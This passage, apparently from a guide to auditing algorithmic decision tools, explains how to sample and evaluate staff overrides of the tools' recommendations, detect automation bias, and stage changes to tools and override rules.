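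The sample also has to be large enough to support a conclusion. If reviewers read 100 randomly chosen overrides and approve of 60, the true share of sound overrides could easily be anywhere from 50 to 70 per cent. A sample of that size is enough to rule out that staff are nearly always right when they override, but not enough to detect a small improvement the next year.

The auditor should next measure whether the overrides improved outcomes, by comparing staff decisions with the tool's recommendations at the same rate of release, hiring or investigation. If the law and the organisation allow it, hiding the recommendation in a random share of cases will also show whether the tool helps. The auditor should report stricter and more lenient overrides separately, and break both down by racial group. To measure pressure on staff to agree with the tool, she should check whether pay, promotion or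 discipline depends on agreement, and survey staff anonymously about how often they have followed a recommendation they believed was wrong.

Reviewers then have to find out why the bad decisions happened. They should read the files without knowing the outcome or who made the decision, and speak to the decision-maker only afterwards. A single mistake rarely justifies a new rule, but some patterns of mistakes do.

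| What the audit finds | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Many people reject the tool for the same checkable reason and are usually right | The tool lacks a useful fact | Add the fact to the tool |
| Staff accept the ranking but act at a different score | They disagree about the threshold | Managers reconsider the threshold openly |
| One kind of override usually makes results worse | Many people misread the same fact | Require approval for that kind, or forbid it |
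| A few people's overrides do badly over many cases | Poor individual judgement | Give feedback and training first, then limit discretion |
| Staff follow recommendations that the file shows to be wrong | Automation bias, haste or pressure | Record their own view first, allow more time, drop compliance targets |

An agency that changes the tool and the override rule together won't know which change worked. It is better to change one at a time and introduce each change to offices in random order, in stages. The auditor should then draw a new sample, because staff may respond to a revised tool in ways its designers didn't expect.

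An agency that forbids a kind of override stops learning whether those overrides would have been right. If mistakes would do little harm, the agency could still allow these overrides in a small random share of cases and compare the results every year. When a mistake could kill someone, staff can instead record the override they would have made, and reviewers can check it against the file.
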